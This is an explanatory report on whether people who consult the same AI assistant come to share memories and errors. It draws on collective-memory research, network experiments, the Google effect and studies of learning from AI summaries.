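# Does consulting the same AI assistant make a population's memories and beliefs converge?

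## What would it mean for a population's memory to converge?

Collective memory is the set of memories that members of a group share, such as who won a war or how a family came to live where it does. People have long acquired these memories from relatives, schools, newspapers and monuments. Hundreds of millions of people now also ask AI assistants about the past. These assistants are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. A handful of companies operate the assistants that most people use. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether consulting the same assistant makes people's memories and beliefs more alike, and whether its users then come to share its mistakes.

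One such mistake concerned the papacy. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. When the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested four assistants on the news that year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope, the newsletter Popular Information reported. Copilot even gave the correct date of Francis's death while describing him as still in office, according to the technology site TechStory. If ten thousand people asked one of these assistants for news from the Vatican, they might all get slightly different, mostly accurate answers with the same wrong pope. Some readers would know better, and some would check. The rest might remember the error, and thousands of people who had never met would then share a mistake from a single source. It is unknown whether readers did remember it, because the testers graded the answers and did not follow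 readers.

### Two senses of collective memory

Maurice Halbwachs, the French sociologist who founded the study of collective memory in the 1920s, never made clear what kind of thing it is, and scholars have since defined it in two ways. Hirst, Yamashiro and Coman compare these definitions in *Collective Memory from a Psychological Perspective*. The first is that collective memory consists of the public symbols a society maintains, such as memorials and archives. The second is that it consists of individual memories that members of a community share and that bear on the community's identity. Critics of the second definition object that it reduces collective memory to a set of individual memories and ignores the independent role of institutions. Hirst and colleagues accept this point but reply that individuals do the remembering, and that a scholar who looks only at monuments cannot explain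 why some efforts to shape memory succeed and others fail.

The question about assistants concerns what individuals remember, so this report uses the term in the second sense from here on, but without the condition that the memories matter to the group's identity. Psychologists who study mnemonic convergence, a rise in the average overlap between what members of a group remember, usually leave identity aside and use word lists or short stories that have no personal importance to participants. As Hirst and colleagues describe it, they work on the assumption that one can study how memories come to match without settling how the match affects the group's sense of itself.

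Neither definition requires the memories to be true. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), an article on how language models present the past, borrows the phrase "history as people remember it" and adds that this history need not match what professional historians have established.

### Remembering, believing and having an opinion

Since Frederic Bartlett's experiments in the early twentieth century, psychologists have understood remembering as reconstruction. A person keeps fragments and fills the gaps with schemata, which are general expectations about how such things usually go. For example, many Americans shown a list of names wrongly recognise Alexander Hamilton as a former US president. Hamilton was a founder of the country and his name is very familiar, and Hirst and colleagues point out that familiarity produces this kind of false recognition in the laboratory. Americans share the mistake because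 they share the background that produces it, without anyone having to teach it to them. An error common to a population is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a common source of misinformation.

When people reconstruct a memory, they can also add new material, so an account they read today can supply fragments of what they later recall about an older event. According to the 2012 article *Memory's Malleability*, this openness is what allows individual memories to become shared and then collective.

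Memories, beliefs and opinions are different things. Someone may remember the evening of the papal election, or only the fact that Leo XIV won it. Believing that Leo is pope means taking the statement to be true, which a person can do without remembering having learned it. The view that the cardinals chose well is an opinion, a judgement that no record can settle. A person can easily have one of the three without another, for example by remembering that an assistant named Francis as the current pope but not believing it.

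Researchers test memory by asking people to write down what they recall, belief by asking how believable a statement is, and opinion with attitude surveys. *Collective minds* (Momennejad, 2022) reviews experiments that measure belief this way. An experiment in which an assistant shifts people's opinions therefore does not show that it has changed what they remember. The three do influence one another, though. Hirst and colleagues cite a study of retracted news reports about the Iraq war, in which Americans were less likely than Australians or Germans to revise their memories and beliefs after the retraction.

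### Measuring overlap

To say that memories have converged, one needs a number for how alike they are. Momennejad, Duker and Coman (2019), in *Bridge ties bind collective memories*, had participants read a story containing 30 items of interest and later write down what they remembered. For each person the researchers marked every item 1 if the person recalled it and 0 if not. The mnemonic similarity score for two people, A and B, is the number of items that both recalled divided by the number that at least one of them recalled:

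$$S(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In their example, which uses four items, A recalls items 1 and 2, and B recalls items 2 and 4. They have one item in common (item 2) and three between them (1, 2 and 4), so the score is 1/3. A score of 0 means that they recalled nothing in common, and 1 means that their recollections match exactly. The convergence score for a whole group is the average over all pairs. If a third person recalls only item 2, that person scores 1/2 with A and 1/2 with B, and the group's average is 4/9, or about 0.44. Researchers compare the average before and after some event, such as a round of conversations.

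The score can rise because people forget. If A loses item 1 and B loses item 4, each is left with only item 2, and the score rises from 1/3 to 1 although both now know less. The score also doesn't account for chance. Two people who each recall two of four items at random will have one in common on average, so the 1/3 in the example is not evidence that A and B influenced each other. Momennejad describes a variant that correlates the two people's rows of ones and zeros, and so counts an item that both forgot as agreement. A and B score zero on that variant.

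The most awkward property of the score is that a shared error can raise it. Suppose an assistant gives A and B an account containing a detail, F, that never happened. A now recalls 1, 2 and F, and B recalls 2, 4 and F. They share two items out of four, so the error has raised the score from 1/3 to 1/2. The original procedure would not count F, because its list has slots only for items from the story. To measure whether people are converging on mistakes, a researcher has to add slots for those mistakes.

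People's memories can therefore become more or less alike, and more or less accurate, in any combination. The table starts from the same A and B, and F and G stand for two different false details.

| Outcome | A recalls | B recalls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 1/3 |
| More alike, more accurate | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| More alike, less accurate | 1, 2, F | 2, 4, F | 1/2 |
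| Less alike, more accurate | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1/4 |
| Less alike, less accurate | 1, 2, F | 2, 4, G | 1/5 |

An assistant could plausibly produce any of these. It might fill the gaps in everyone's knowledge with the same true facts, as a good encyclopedia does. It might answer each user's own questions, so that A learns something true that B never asks about. It might invent different falsehoods for different people, which would make their memories less accurate and less alike. The worry about shared mistakes concerns only the case where A and B both acquire F.

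Real answers mix the cases. The Vatican account above would have given its readers several true details and one false one, making them more alike on both. *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories* (Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among people. Its 170 participants memorised lists of related words, such as "wind", "breathe" and "fresh". Each list left out a central word ("air") that people tend to recall anyway. After each participant had gone over the lists with three partners in turn, participants' memories overlapped more for both the listed words and the missing ones. Participants also recalled more of both, so it is hard to say whether their memories had become more or less accurate. Every participant took part in conversations, so it is unclear how much of the increased overlap came from the partners and how much from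 trying to recall the words again.

When A and B both acquire F, their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. If two people each get one question in ten wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same question one time in a hundred, and perhaps in different ways. If they copy their answers from one source, both will be wrong one time in ten and give the same wrong answer. The papal error was correlated across assistants as well as users, so a person who checked ChatGPT against Gemini would have found that they agreed.

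An error rate does not show whether people's memories or beliefs are converging. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Such errors would give voters a common false picture only if many voters received the same ones. Scattered errors would leave voters worse informed and less alike.

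### The hypothesis and what it requires

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article in a cognitive science journal, devotes two sentences to the claim that assistants make memories converge. Sourati and colleagues first report that people who remember events together align their memories, reinforcing the details they share and forgetting those that nobody mentions. They then argue that language models can amplify this on a global scale, because millions of users see the same suggestions, "promoting convergence in what people collectively remember and express". They cite research for the first point and extrapolate the second from it.

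Extrapolating from the conversation experiments to AI assistants is reasonable, but it is a large step. Participants in those experiments have all studied the same material, and they can forget what nobody mentions only because they once knew it. Someone who asks an assistant about a medieval siege may have no earlier memory to align with other people's. That person is learning, so any convergence would have to happen through a different mechanism.

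Most of the evidence that Sourati and colleagues review concerns language, perspective and reasoning. Texts that people have polished with a language model become more uniform in complexity and reveal less about their authors. When GPT-3.5, an older model, answered surveys about values 1,000 times, its answers varied much less than those of human respondents. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike. The finding closest to memory is that people who wrote with a language model recalled less, which doesn't show whether they remembered the same things. Sourati and colleagues list long-term studies of memory retention among the work still missing. *High-Risk Memories* (2026), an audit of how AI applications represent Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, also concludes that the long-term consequences for individual and collective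 remembrance "remain unclear".

Sourati and colleagues accept that some convergence helps, because too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and communicate.

The full hypothesis requires four things to happen in sequence: assistants give similar answers to different users, users absorb those answers, users retain and repeat them, and the results feed back into the assistants.

There is some evidence that assistants give different users similar answers, but the similarity can depend on the users' language. In *Same question, different history* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked eleven models in twelve languages who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. The models named Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers in at least 98% of answers to the relevant questions, whatever the language. They named Alexander Popov, whom Russians credit with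 the radio, in 85% of answers to questions in Russian but in only about half of the answers in other languages. Assistants might therefore make Russian speakers more alike in what they remember while keeping them different from everyone else, so a claim about convergence has to specify the population. One reason answers coincide is that assistants use the same sources. In *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's 2026 audit of six chatbots' answers about the news, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source.

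Users who read an answer may not absorb it, because they may skim it, doubt it or already know better, and those who do absorb it may later forget it. If, to use invented figures, 90% of a population receives the same false detail, 30% of those people accept it, and half of those who accept it still hold it a month later, then 13.5% of the population holds it. The similarity score depends on pairs, however, and the chance that two people picked at random both hold the detail is 13.5% of 13.5%, or under 2%. Users could raise that figure by repeating the detail to friends who never asked an assistant anything.

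Those three links would be enough to make memories more alike once, but the effect would reinforce itself only if the shared content returned to the assistants. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which model output enters human speech and writing, which then become training data for later models. The papal error was unlikely to persist through such a loop, because the web soon held a great deal of text naming Leo XIV, and a model that learned from it would get the name right. There would be far less text contradicting an invented detail about a little-known inventor.

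## How do memories converge among people who talk to one another?

People soon talk about most of what happens to them. *Memory's Malleability* cites a diary study in which participants had discussed 62% of the events they recorded by the evening of the day they happened. In another study, 33 students visited a morgue on a field trip, and after three rounds of retelling, 881 people knew about the visit. False details from an AI assistant could spread in the same way.

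Conversation makes memories more alike in two ways. Listeners take in details that a speaker mentions, including false ones, and they find it harder to recall related details that the speaker leaves out.

### Taking in someone else's detail

Social contagion of memory occurs when one person's recollection, true or false, enters another person's memory. To observe it, researchers need a detail that participants could only have got from someone else. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which pairs of people looked at household scenes. One member of each pair secretly worked for the researchers and, when the two recalled the scenes together, mentioned objects that had not been there. The real participants later falsely recalled many of these objects when tested alone. In a similar experiment by Meade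 and Roediger, participants were more likely to accept false details that suited the picture, but they also accepted some that did not.

Kękuś and colleagues showed 36 pairs of people a silent film about an electrician who steals things while repairing household appliances. Without knowing it, the two partners watched versions that differed in eight details, such as whether the thief's cap was red or black. Each pair then answered 12 questions together on a video call. Four of the questions concerned details that differed, so the partners unintentionally misinformed each other. When tested alone afterwards, participants gave fewer correct answers about the differing details they had discussed than about those they had not.

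When a partner's remark conflicted with what participants had seen, they usually answered correctly later if they had questioned it and wrongly if they had let it pass. For example, the partner might say that a cap was black when the participant had seen a red one. Questioning the remark may not have caused the better answers, though, because participants chose when to object, and those who clearly remembered a red cap were probably more likely to do so.

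B may accept a black cap to avoid the awkwardness of disagreeing with A. In an experiment that Kękuś and colleagues cite, twice as many participants gave in to misinformation when they thought they were supplying pilot data as when they thought that police and courts would use their answers and that the most accurate participants would win money. People who go along to avoid awkwardness have not changed their memories and should return to their own version when they answer alone. B may also accept A's version because A seems more likely to be right, which depends on how sure B is and how credible A seems. That influence can persist when B answers alone.

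Sometimes the memory itself changes. B pictures a black cap and thinks the detail came from the film, when it came from A. This is a source monitoring error, a mistake about where a remembered detail came from.

People probably accept what an assistant says mainly because they believe it knows better, since disagreeing with it in private risks little embarrassment. But according to *Memory's Malleability*, the person who does most of the talking shapes a group's shared account more than someone the group regards as an expert. Assistants tend to produce most of the words in a conversation, so they may also influence people in this way.

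### Forgetting what a speaker leaves out

Recalling one thing can make a related thing harder to recall, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. *Do public speeches induce "collective" forgetting?* (Stone, Luminet and colleagues, 2022) explains the standard experiment. Participants learn a list of pairs such as animal–cat, animal–dog, vegetable–pea and vegetable–broccoli. They then practise only some of them, for instance by completing "animal–c___". When they later try to recall the whole list, they remember "cat" best, because they practised it. They remember "dog" worst, even though they didn't practise "pea" or "broccoli" either.

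A common explanation for this is inhibition. To retrieve "cat", a person has to suppress "dog", which competes with it as another animal on the list, and the suppression outlasts the task. "Dog" is still in memory but comes to mind less easily. Simple fading can't explain the effect, because "dog" and "pea" have had the same time to fade.

The same thing happens to people who only listen. In *Building a collective memory* (2018), Hirst and Coman argue that listeners silently retrieve the memory along with the speaker and so suppress the same competing memories, an effect called socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting. If A reminisces to B about the speeches at a wedding and never mentions the quarrel that interrupted them, both will later find the quarrel harder to recall, so their memories of the wedding will overlap more.

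Listeners can even forget details that the speaker never knew. When people who had lived in New York on 11 September 2001 recalled that day with a stranger, the stranger's account made related parts of their own day harder to remember. Early reports suggested that the forgetting lasts less than a day. Hirst and Coman review more recent work that found it after a week, and after a month when people had practised recall enough, especially in sessions spread over time.

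The effect depends on who is speaking, presumably because listeners try harder to remember along with someone they feel connected to. Princeton students showed it after a podcast in which a fellow Princeton student selectively recounted material they had read. They did not show it when the speaker came from Yale, unless the researchers had first prompted them to think of themselves simply as students. The effect also depends on what the speaker omits. In another experiment, Americans read about atrocities by soldiers in Iraq, along with justifications for them, and then heard an account that omitted the justifications. They forgot the justifications if the soldiers were Iraqi but not if they were American. Hirst and Coman suggest that the account of American atrocities threatened the listeners' identity, which motivated them to remember the justifications.

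### Conversations in small networks

Conversations that change individual listeners' memories don't necessarily give a whole group a shared memory, since different speakers may influence the same listener in different directions. Coman, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether they do in *Mnemonic convergence in social networks* (2016), using fourteen groups of ten people. According to Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016), participants read about four fictitious Peace Corps volunteers and typed what they remembered. Each then chatted by text with three others, for two and a half minutes at a time, and typed their recollections again. After the chats, members of a group remembered more of the same things and also tended to forget the same things.

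The researchers decided who would talk to whom. In some groups, people talked mostly within a subgroup, while other groups had no such divisions. Momennejad reports that the undivided groups converged more. Two people's memories aligned most if they had talked to each other directly, and less the more intermediaries stood between them. This gradient is good evidence that conversation caused the convergence. Recalling the stories a second time might also make memories more alike, but there is no reason that effect would depend on people's distance in the network.

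Momennejad and colleagues (2019) then kept the shape of the network fixed and varied the order of the chats. They put 192 people from Princeton into twelve networks of 16, each with four clusters of four. Everyone read the 30-item story, about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's home, and wrote down what they recalled. Each person then had four anonymous text chats of 150 seconds, three with the other members of their cluster and one with someone in a neighbouring cluster, and wrote down the story again. In six networks the chat between clusters came first, and in the other six it came last.

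The researchers measured how much the average mnemonic similarity score rose between the two tests.

| Pairs compared | Rise when chats between clusters came first | Rise when they came last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the network | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.052 |
| People in the same cluster | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.006 |
| People in neighbouring clusters who had not chatted | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.061 |

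The p-value of 0.052 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It means that if the order made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in twenty experiments. The effective sample is also small, because the comparison is between networks rather than the 192 individual people, and there were only six networks of each kind. An effect of order on the whole network is therefore plausible but far from certain.

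Momennejad and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for why the timing of chats with outsiders matters. An early chat with an outsider brings new details into a cluster, and its members share them in the three chats that follow. When the outsider comes last, the four members' memories change in different ways, and they have no time left to reconcile their versions.

The overall rise matters more than the gap for the question about AI assistants. The rise was about 0.2 in both conditions after ten minutes of chat, though some of it may come from the second attempt at recall, as in the experiment by Valle and colleagues.

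The design also limited how far influence could spread. Each person had one chat outside their cluster, and all of these chats happened in the same round, so a detail could cross from one cluster to the next but no further. As expected, the order of chats made no detectable difference to how similar people in distant clusters were (p = 0.39). In a real population, details can cross between groups any number of times, but the population is also much larger than 16 people.

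It isn't clear which kind of network converges most. In *An experimental study of the formation of collective memories in social networks* (2019), Geana, Duker and Coman found that clustered networks converged more than unclustered ones, the opposite of the 2016 result. Their clustered networks began with the conversations between clusters, which may explain the reversal. The researchers also used a different score, which counts details that both people forgot as agreement, and analysed only nine networks after discarding three in which several participants recalled very little. In both studies, memories became more alike after the conversations.

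Participants in these experiments mostly converged on accurate memories. In the 2019 experiment with the 30-item story, distortions made up less than 1% of what people recalled, and Momennejad and colleagues accept that this limits what they can conclude about false collective memories. Valle and colleagues used word lists, which produce far more errors. In their experiment, false recall seemed to rise more in unclustered networks than in clustered ones, though again the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

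### Errors that people share without a common source

People can also share an error that nobody seems to have passed on, like the belief that Alexander Hamilton was president. Many remember the Monopoly board game's mascot wearing a monocle, which he has never had. This is an example of the visual Mandela effect, named after the false memory, common on the internet, that Nelson Mandela died in prison during apartheid.

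In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories* (2022), Prasad and Bainbridge showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 well-known logos and characters and asked which was correct. For seven of the images, people chose one particular wrong version more often than the right one. In another experiment, participants spontaneously made the same mistakes when recalling the images. People chose the wrong version even when they had seen the right one a few minutes earlier, according to an article in The Conversation about the research.

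Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* (2024), an independent replication with 389 participants, found the effect for all seven images and for an eighth, Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. It also found a statistical error in the original study. With the correct test, the original data no longer supported the effect for one image, Waldo from *Where's Waldo?*, but the new data did. The replication's test statistics imply that about 274 people chose the same wrong version of C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, and 85 chose the right one.

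No one has found a single cause. Prasad and Bainbridge found that people did not look at these images differently from others. Cosmos' *Probing false memories* reports that they also checked the top 100 Google Images results for each of the seven and concluded that most of what people see is the correct version. Search results are an imperfect guide to what people saw as children, and years of online discussion may have spread some of the mistakes. Still, it is hard to see how a common source could account for all of them.

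These results give researchers a baseline for shared error. A survey of only one assistant's users would have found 70% of them making the same mistake about C-3PO, and researchers might have blamed the assistant. To attribute a shared mistake to an assistant, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it. The baseline will differ by subject, so one from a study of 40 famous images can't be used for medieval history.

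### One speaker and many listeners

The closest human precedent for an assistant is a speaker who addresses many people at once. In *Convergence on collective memories*, Yamashiro and Hirst (2020) had one speaker recall only some of the material to four listeners. According to Hirst and Coman, the listeners forgot related details that the speaker omitted, and their memories converged on the speaker's version. Their memories converged further if they could talk among themselves afterwards, but only when they and the speaker belonged to the same social group.

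In a similar experiment on belief, Vlasceanu and Coman asked people in 12-person networks how believable they found a set of statements. Some participants then heard a public speaker endorse some of the statements, while the rest did an unrelated task. According to Momennejad, the speech changed how easily the statements came to mind, and the conversations that followed amplified this change and brought people's beliefs closer together.

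*Memory's Malleability* reports Coman and Hirst's finding that a speaker's effects on listeners' memories pass to the people those listeners talk to and grow stronger on the way. Coman, Kolling and colleagues (2012), in *Mnemonic convergence*, found that a public figure's influence on memory spread through conversations between people with similar attitudes. Geana and colleagues cite a later finding that both the reinforcement of what a speaker mentions and the forgetting of what the speaker omits reach only three steps from their source. Enz and Coman (2020), in *Propagation of Health Information in Networked Communities*, found evidence against a strong effect when they traced what a few "seed" individuals recalled through chains of conversations. Memories converged, but the seeds had very little influence on the result, so a group can evidently become more alike without adopting any one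 member's version.

Only one of these studies took place outside the laboratory. In July 2012 King Albert II of Belgium gave a televised speech for the country's national day. Stone and colleagues surveyed Belgians a week before and a week after the speech and asked them each time to list six facts or issues about each of four topics: the economy, the conflict between the country's language groups, Brussels, and Belgian history. The king talked about the economy and language but not about Brussels or history. French speakers who had followed the speech afterwards listed fewer points on the topics he had covered than on those he had not. They also listed fewer points on the covered topics than French speakers who had missed the speech. Dutch speakers showed no such effect, perhaps because many saw the king, who spoke much better French than Dutch, as an outsider.

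This result comes from very few people. Of the 316 who answered the first survey, 92 answered the second, and only 35 of those had followed the speech, 16 of them French speakers. Stone and colleagues call the study exploratory. They had not planned to compare the language groups, and a direct test found no significant difference in the pattern between them (p = 0.17). They also did not measure whether listeners' memories overlapped more afterwards. They found that people had less to say about a topic after a speech on it, which could make an audience more alike or just less forthcoming.

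### What changes when the speaker is an assistant

When people talk to one another, their influence on each other's memories weakens with every step. If each person talks to four others and no two circles overlap, a memory that travels three steps reaches at most 4 + 12 + 36 = 52 people. An AI assistant with a million users is one step from all of them, and each user can start a new chain. Direct contact produced the strongest alignment in the 2016 experiment, so a large population that consults the same assistant could in principle converge much faster than one whose members only talk to one another.

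One difference between an assistant and a human speaker is that the assistant did not live through the events it describes. Participants in the contagion experiments believed their partners partly because the partners had apparently seen the same film. A person who was at a protest has good reason to trust their own memory over an assistant's account of it, but someone who asks about a medieval siege has no memory to compare with the answer. False details should therefore spread most easily on subjects that users know little about, while induced forgetting should spread most easily on subjects they know well.

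Whether an assistant would induce forgetting is uncertain, even on familiar subjects. The effect requires listeners to remember along with the speaker, which the Princeton students did not do when the speaker was from Yale. Users may not feel they share a group with an assistant. They may also be asking because they can't remember, which would leave them nothing to retrieve as they read.

People who consult an assistant also choose their own topics. The king chose the topics for his viewers, who all heard about the economy and language on the same evening. An assistant's answers will leave out different things for different people unless many ask about the same thing, as they might after a disaster or before an election. But a user can return to a topic repeatedly over several weeks, and in the laboratory, induced forgetting lasted longest when repetition was spaced. Users can also challenge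 an answer, which television viewers can't do.

Finally, a hub makes people converge only to the extent that they hear the same things from it, and an assistant can vary its answers. The king's viewers all heard the same words, apart from the difference in language. If one user's account of a war leaves out a massacre and another's leaves out the peace treaty, they will tend to forget different things, and their memories may end up less alike than before.

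## What happens when people leave the remembering to an assistant?

Someone who can ask an assistant about a medieval siege at any time has little reason to memorise the details. People relied on notebooks, libraries and well-informed friends in the same way long before computers. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, calls all of these sources external memory, meaning information stored outside a person's own brain. If many people use the same external memory, they may give the same answers without remembering the same things.

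### How a group divides up its memory

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described how couples and close colleagues share the work of remembering, which he called transactive memory. Each member of the group specialises in certain subjects, and everyone knows who knows what. A letter about taxes goes to the member who handles taxes, and the others ask that person when they have a tax question. The group can therefore remember far more than any one member.

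Suppose four people run a small museum where visitors ask about 40 facts, ten each about the town's mills, railway, churches and wartime years. Each person knows all ten facts about one subject and five about the next one on that list, with the wartime specialist knowing five about the mills. Each person remembers only 15 facts, but together they remember all 40, and for 20 of those a second person can spot a mistake. If the railway specialist tells a visitor that the first train arrived in 1848, the mill specialist may object that the mills were getting coal by rail in 1846.

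Now suppose the museum puts all 40 facts into a database. The staff look the facts up and remember only the four that visitors ask about every day.

| | Four specialists | Four people with one database |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that at least one person remembers | 40 | 4 |
| Facts that at least two people remember | 20 | 4 |
| Average mnemonic similarity score | 0.13 | 1 |

The four staff members' memories are now identical because they have forgotten everything that set them apart, although none of them has learned anything from the others. The museum has lost their specialist knowledge, including the overlap between neighbouring subjects that let one person catch another's error. If the database wrongly gives 1848 for the first train, all four will repeat it, because nobody will remember the detail about coal that would have exposed the mistake.

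Real staff would remember whatever interested them. If each of them remembered different facts, their memories would become less alike even though they still gave visitors the same answers. A database also makes mistakes easier to correct once someone finds them. The museum can change the entry, and everyone who looks it up afterwards will get the right year, whereas four people who had memorised the wrong year would each have to unlearn it.

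### The Google effect

In four experiments published in *Science* in 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner tested whether people treat computers as this kind of store. They found that people remember less of what they expect to look up again, a result that became known as the Google effect.

Sparrow and colleagues tested what comes to mind when people don't know an answer. Participants answered easy trivia questions or hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was blue or red, which takes longer when the word's meaning distracts them. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* (Hesselmann, 2020) reports that participants in that experiment were slower on computer words such as "Google" than on other words, especially after hard questions. Sparrow and colleagues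 concluded that the questions had made participants think of the internet.

The other three experiments tested memory itself. Participants typed statements such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain". Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* reports that the researchers told half of them the computer would save their work and half that it would erase it. Those who expected to lose the statements remembered more of them. Columbia News' *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google* reports that, in a variation, participants also recognised more of the statements they believed the computer had erased. In the last experiment, participants typed statements, believing that the computer would save each one in one of five folders. They recalled the folder names better than the statements, and they were particularly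 likely to remember where a statement was when they had forgotten what it said.

People who use an assistant hardly need to remember where information is stored, because it is all in effect in one place. They may still need to remember that there is something to ask about.

None of these experiments involved searching the internet, as The Psychologist pointed out. People might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend, so the experiments don't show that computers are a special threat to memory. This fits Wegner's theory, in which friends were the original external store.

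The colour-naming result has not held up well. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues published a replication with 234 people that found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word more than once, had given participants a number to hold in mind once per block rather than before every word, and had used computer terms chosen in 2006 that were out of date. Hesselmann changed all three and tested 117 people. After hard questions, the 89 people whose data he analysed took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to other words. Taken together, the results were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

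The evidence for the memory result is more mixed. The Hechinger Report describes a meeting of the Association for Psychological Science at which many researchers said they had not found better memory for deleted information than for saved information. Schooler and Storm (2021) then found this effect, but only among participants who had first gone through a practice phase showing that the computer saved files reliably. This suggests that people will rely most on assistants they trust, and that someone who has noticed an assistant make several errors may make more effort to remember.

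*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate overall effect. For the studies that measured behaviour, the effect size was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61). An effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

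We can learn little from this figure about how much people forget when they expect a computer to save something. The behavioural group includes the 2011 experiments but also a comparison of reading exams on screen and on paper. Across the whole analysis, individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, and an effect of 4.38 would mean that two groups' scores barely overlapped. Gong and Yang included only published work, so they would have missed unpublished failed replications. The articles date from 2011 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

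Another of Gong and Yang's results may matter more for shared errors. In studies of "cognitive self-esteem", people's confidence in their own memory and thinking, the effect size was 0.91, with a wide confidence interval (0.23 to 1.59). Gong and Yang suggest that people who look things up online may start to credit themselves with the internet's knowledge. If the museum's staff still felt like experts on the railway after forgetting most of its history, they would see no reason to check the database.

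### Is an assistant a partner or a notebook?

Wegner and Ward later extended transactive memory theory from people to technology. Finley and colleagues objected in a 2018 book that a device is not a memory partner. They gave three reasons, which Finley repeats in the 2025 article. First, people scatter their external memory across photo albums, calendars, notes and searches, and it is unclear which of these would count as the partner. Second, human memory reconstructs the past and can distort it, while a device reproduces what someone put into it. Third, a device has no agency and little or no model of what its user knows, so it can't help decide who should remember what.

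Conversational assistants weaken all of these reasons to some extent. People can ask one assistant the questions they used to divide among friends, books and websites. Assistants also compose each answer afresh, as a colleague would, so they are less consistent than a notebook and can get a date right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

On the third point, Finley asked ChatGPT in July 2024 whether it had a mental model of its user. It replied that it had none in the human sense but could use the current conversation and, if the user allowed it, earlier ones. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but the ability to draw on earlier conversations does distinguish it from a notebook. Finley concludes that the distinction between social and technological memory has begun to weaken but that meaningful differences remain.

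The most important remaining difference is that members of a transactive memory system depend on one another. People can come to depend on an assistant, whether or not it deserves to be called a partner, without anyone depending on them. The railway specialist keeps up with railway history partly because colleagues will ask about it. An assistant doesn't pass other users' railway questions to that specialist, so it gives nobody a reason to become one.

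People are unlikely to depend on an assistant equally for everything. In surveys and experiments that Finley reviews, people preferred their own memory for personal experiences and everyday skills, and devices for facts and procedures that they rarely needed. If they treat assistants like those devices, the museum's staff would remember last year's flood themselves and ask the assistant about the railway.

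### Learning from a summary instead of from sources

Depending on an assistant may also change how well people learn what they do read. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania published seven experiments on this in 2025, with 10,462 participants in total. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes the design most of them shared. The researchers randomly assigned people to learn about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or from ordinary Google links. Participants could search or ask questions for as long as they liked, then wrote advice on the topic to a friend.

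*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. The first involved 1,104 people and the gardening task. ChatGPT users might have written less just because they saw less varied information, so the researchers gave all 1,979 people in the second experiment the same facts. Participants typed one query and received these facts either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third experiment, everyone used Google to learn how to lead a healthier life, and the researchers compared its standard links with its AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the results.

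Melumad and Yun measured depth of knowledge partly by asking participants. People who had learned from summaries reported learning fewer new things, putting less thought into their advice and feeling less ownership of it. They also spent less time learning and writing. The researchers also analysed the advice. Price (2025) reports in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* that advice from people who had used language models was shorter, contained fewer factual references and was more similar to other participants' advice. Melumad reports that learning from summaries produced shallower knowledge even when the facts were the same, and even when the platform was the same.

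The similarity result bears most directly on convergence, but it does not necessarily mean that people took more of the same facts from the chatbot, because short texts can be more alike simply by leaving more out. Suppose two people who used a chatbot give three tips each, numbers 1, 2 and 3 and numbers 1, 2 and 4. They share two of the four different tips they list between them, for a similarity score of 1/2. Two people who used web search give five tips each, numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and numbers 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8. They share the same two tips but list eight between them, so their score is 1/4. The chatbot users score higher only because they give fewer tips that just one of them mentions.

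This would still affect what people pass on. If a thousand people each tell a friend how to plant tomatoes, and most of them mention only watering and sunlight, fewer of the friends will hear about crop rotation. However, the friends may not follow the advice. In one of the experiments, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and they were less willing to adopt it. Advice from an assistant's users might therefore be more uniform than other advice but spread less far.

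Participants wrote their advice right after finishing their research, so the experiments did not test long-term memory. The texts may also leave out things participants remembered at the time, since someone who put little effort into writing could easily have omitted a tip they knew. Hedrih adds that the first experiments had participants advise an imaginary friend, and that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, although later experiments found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally.

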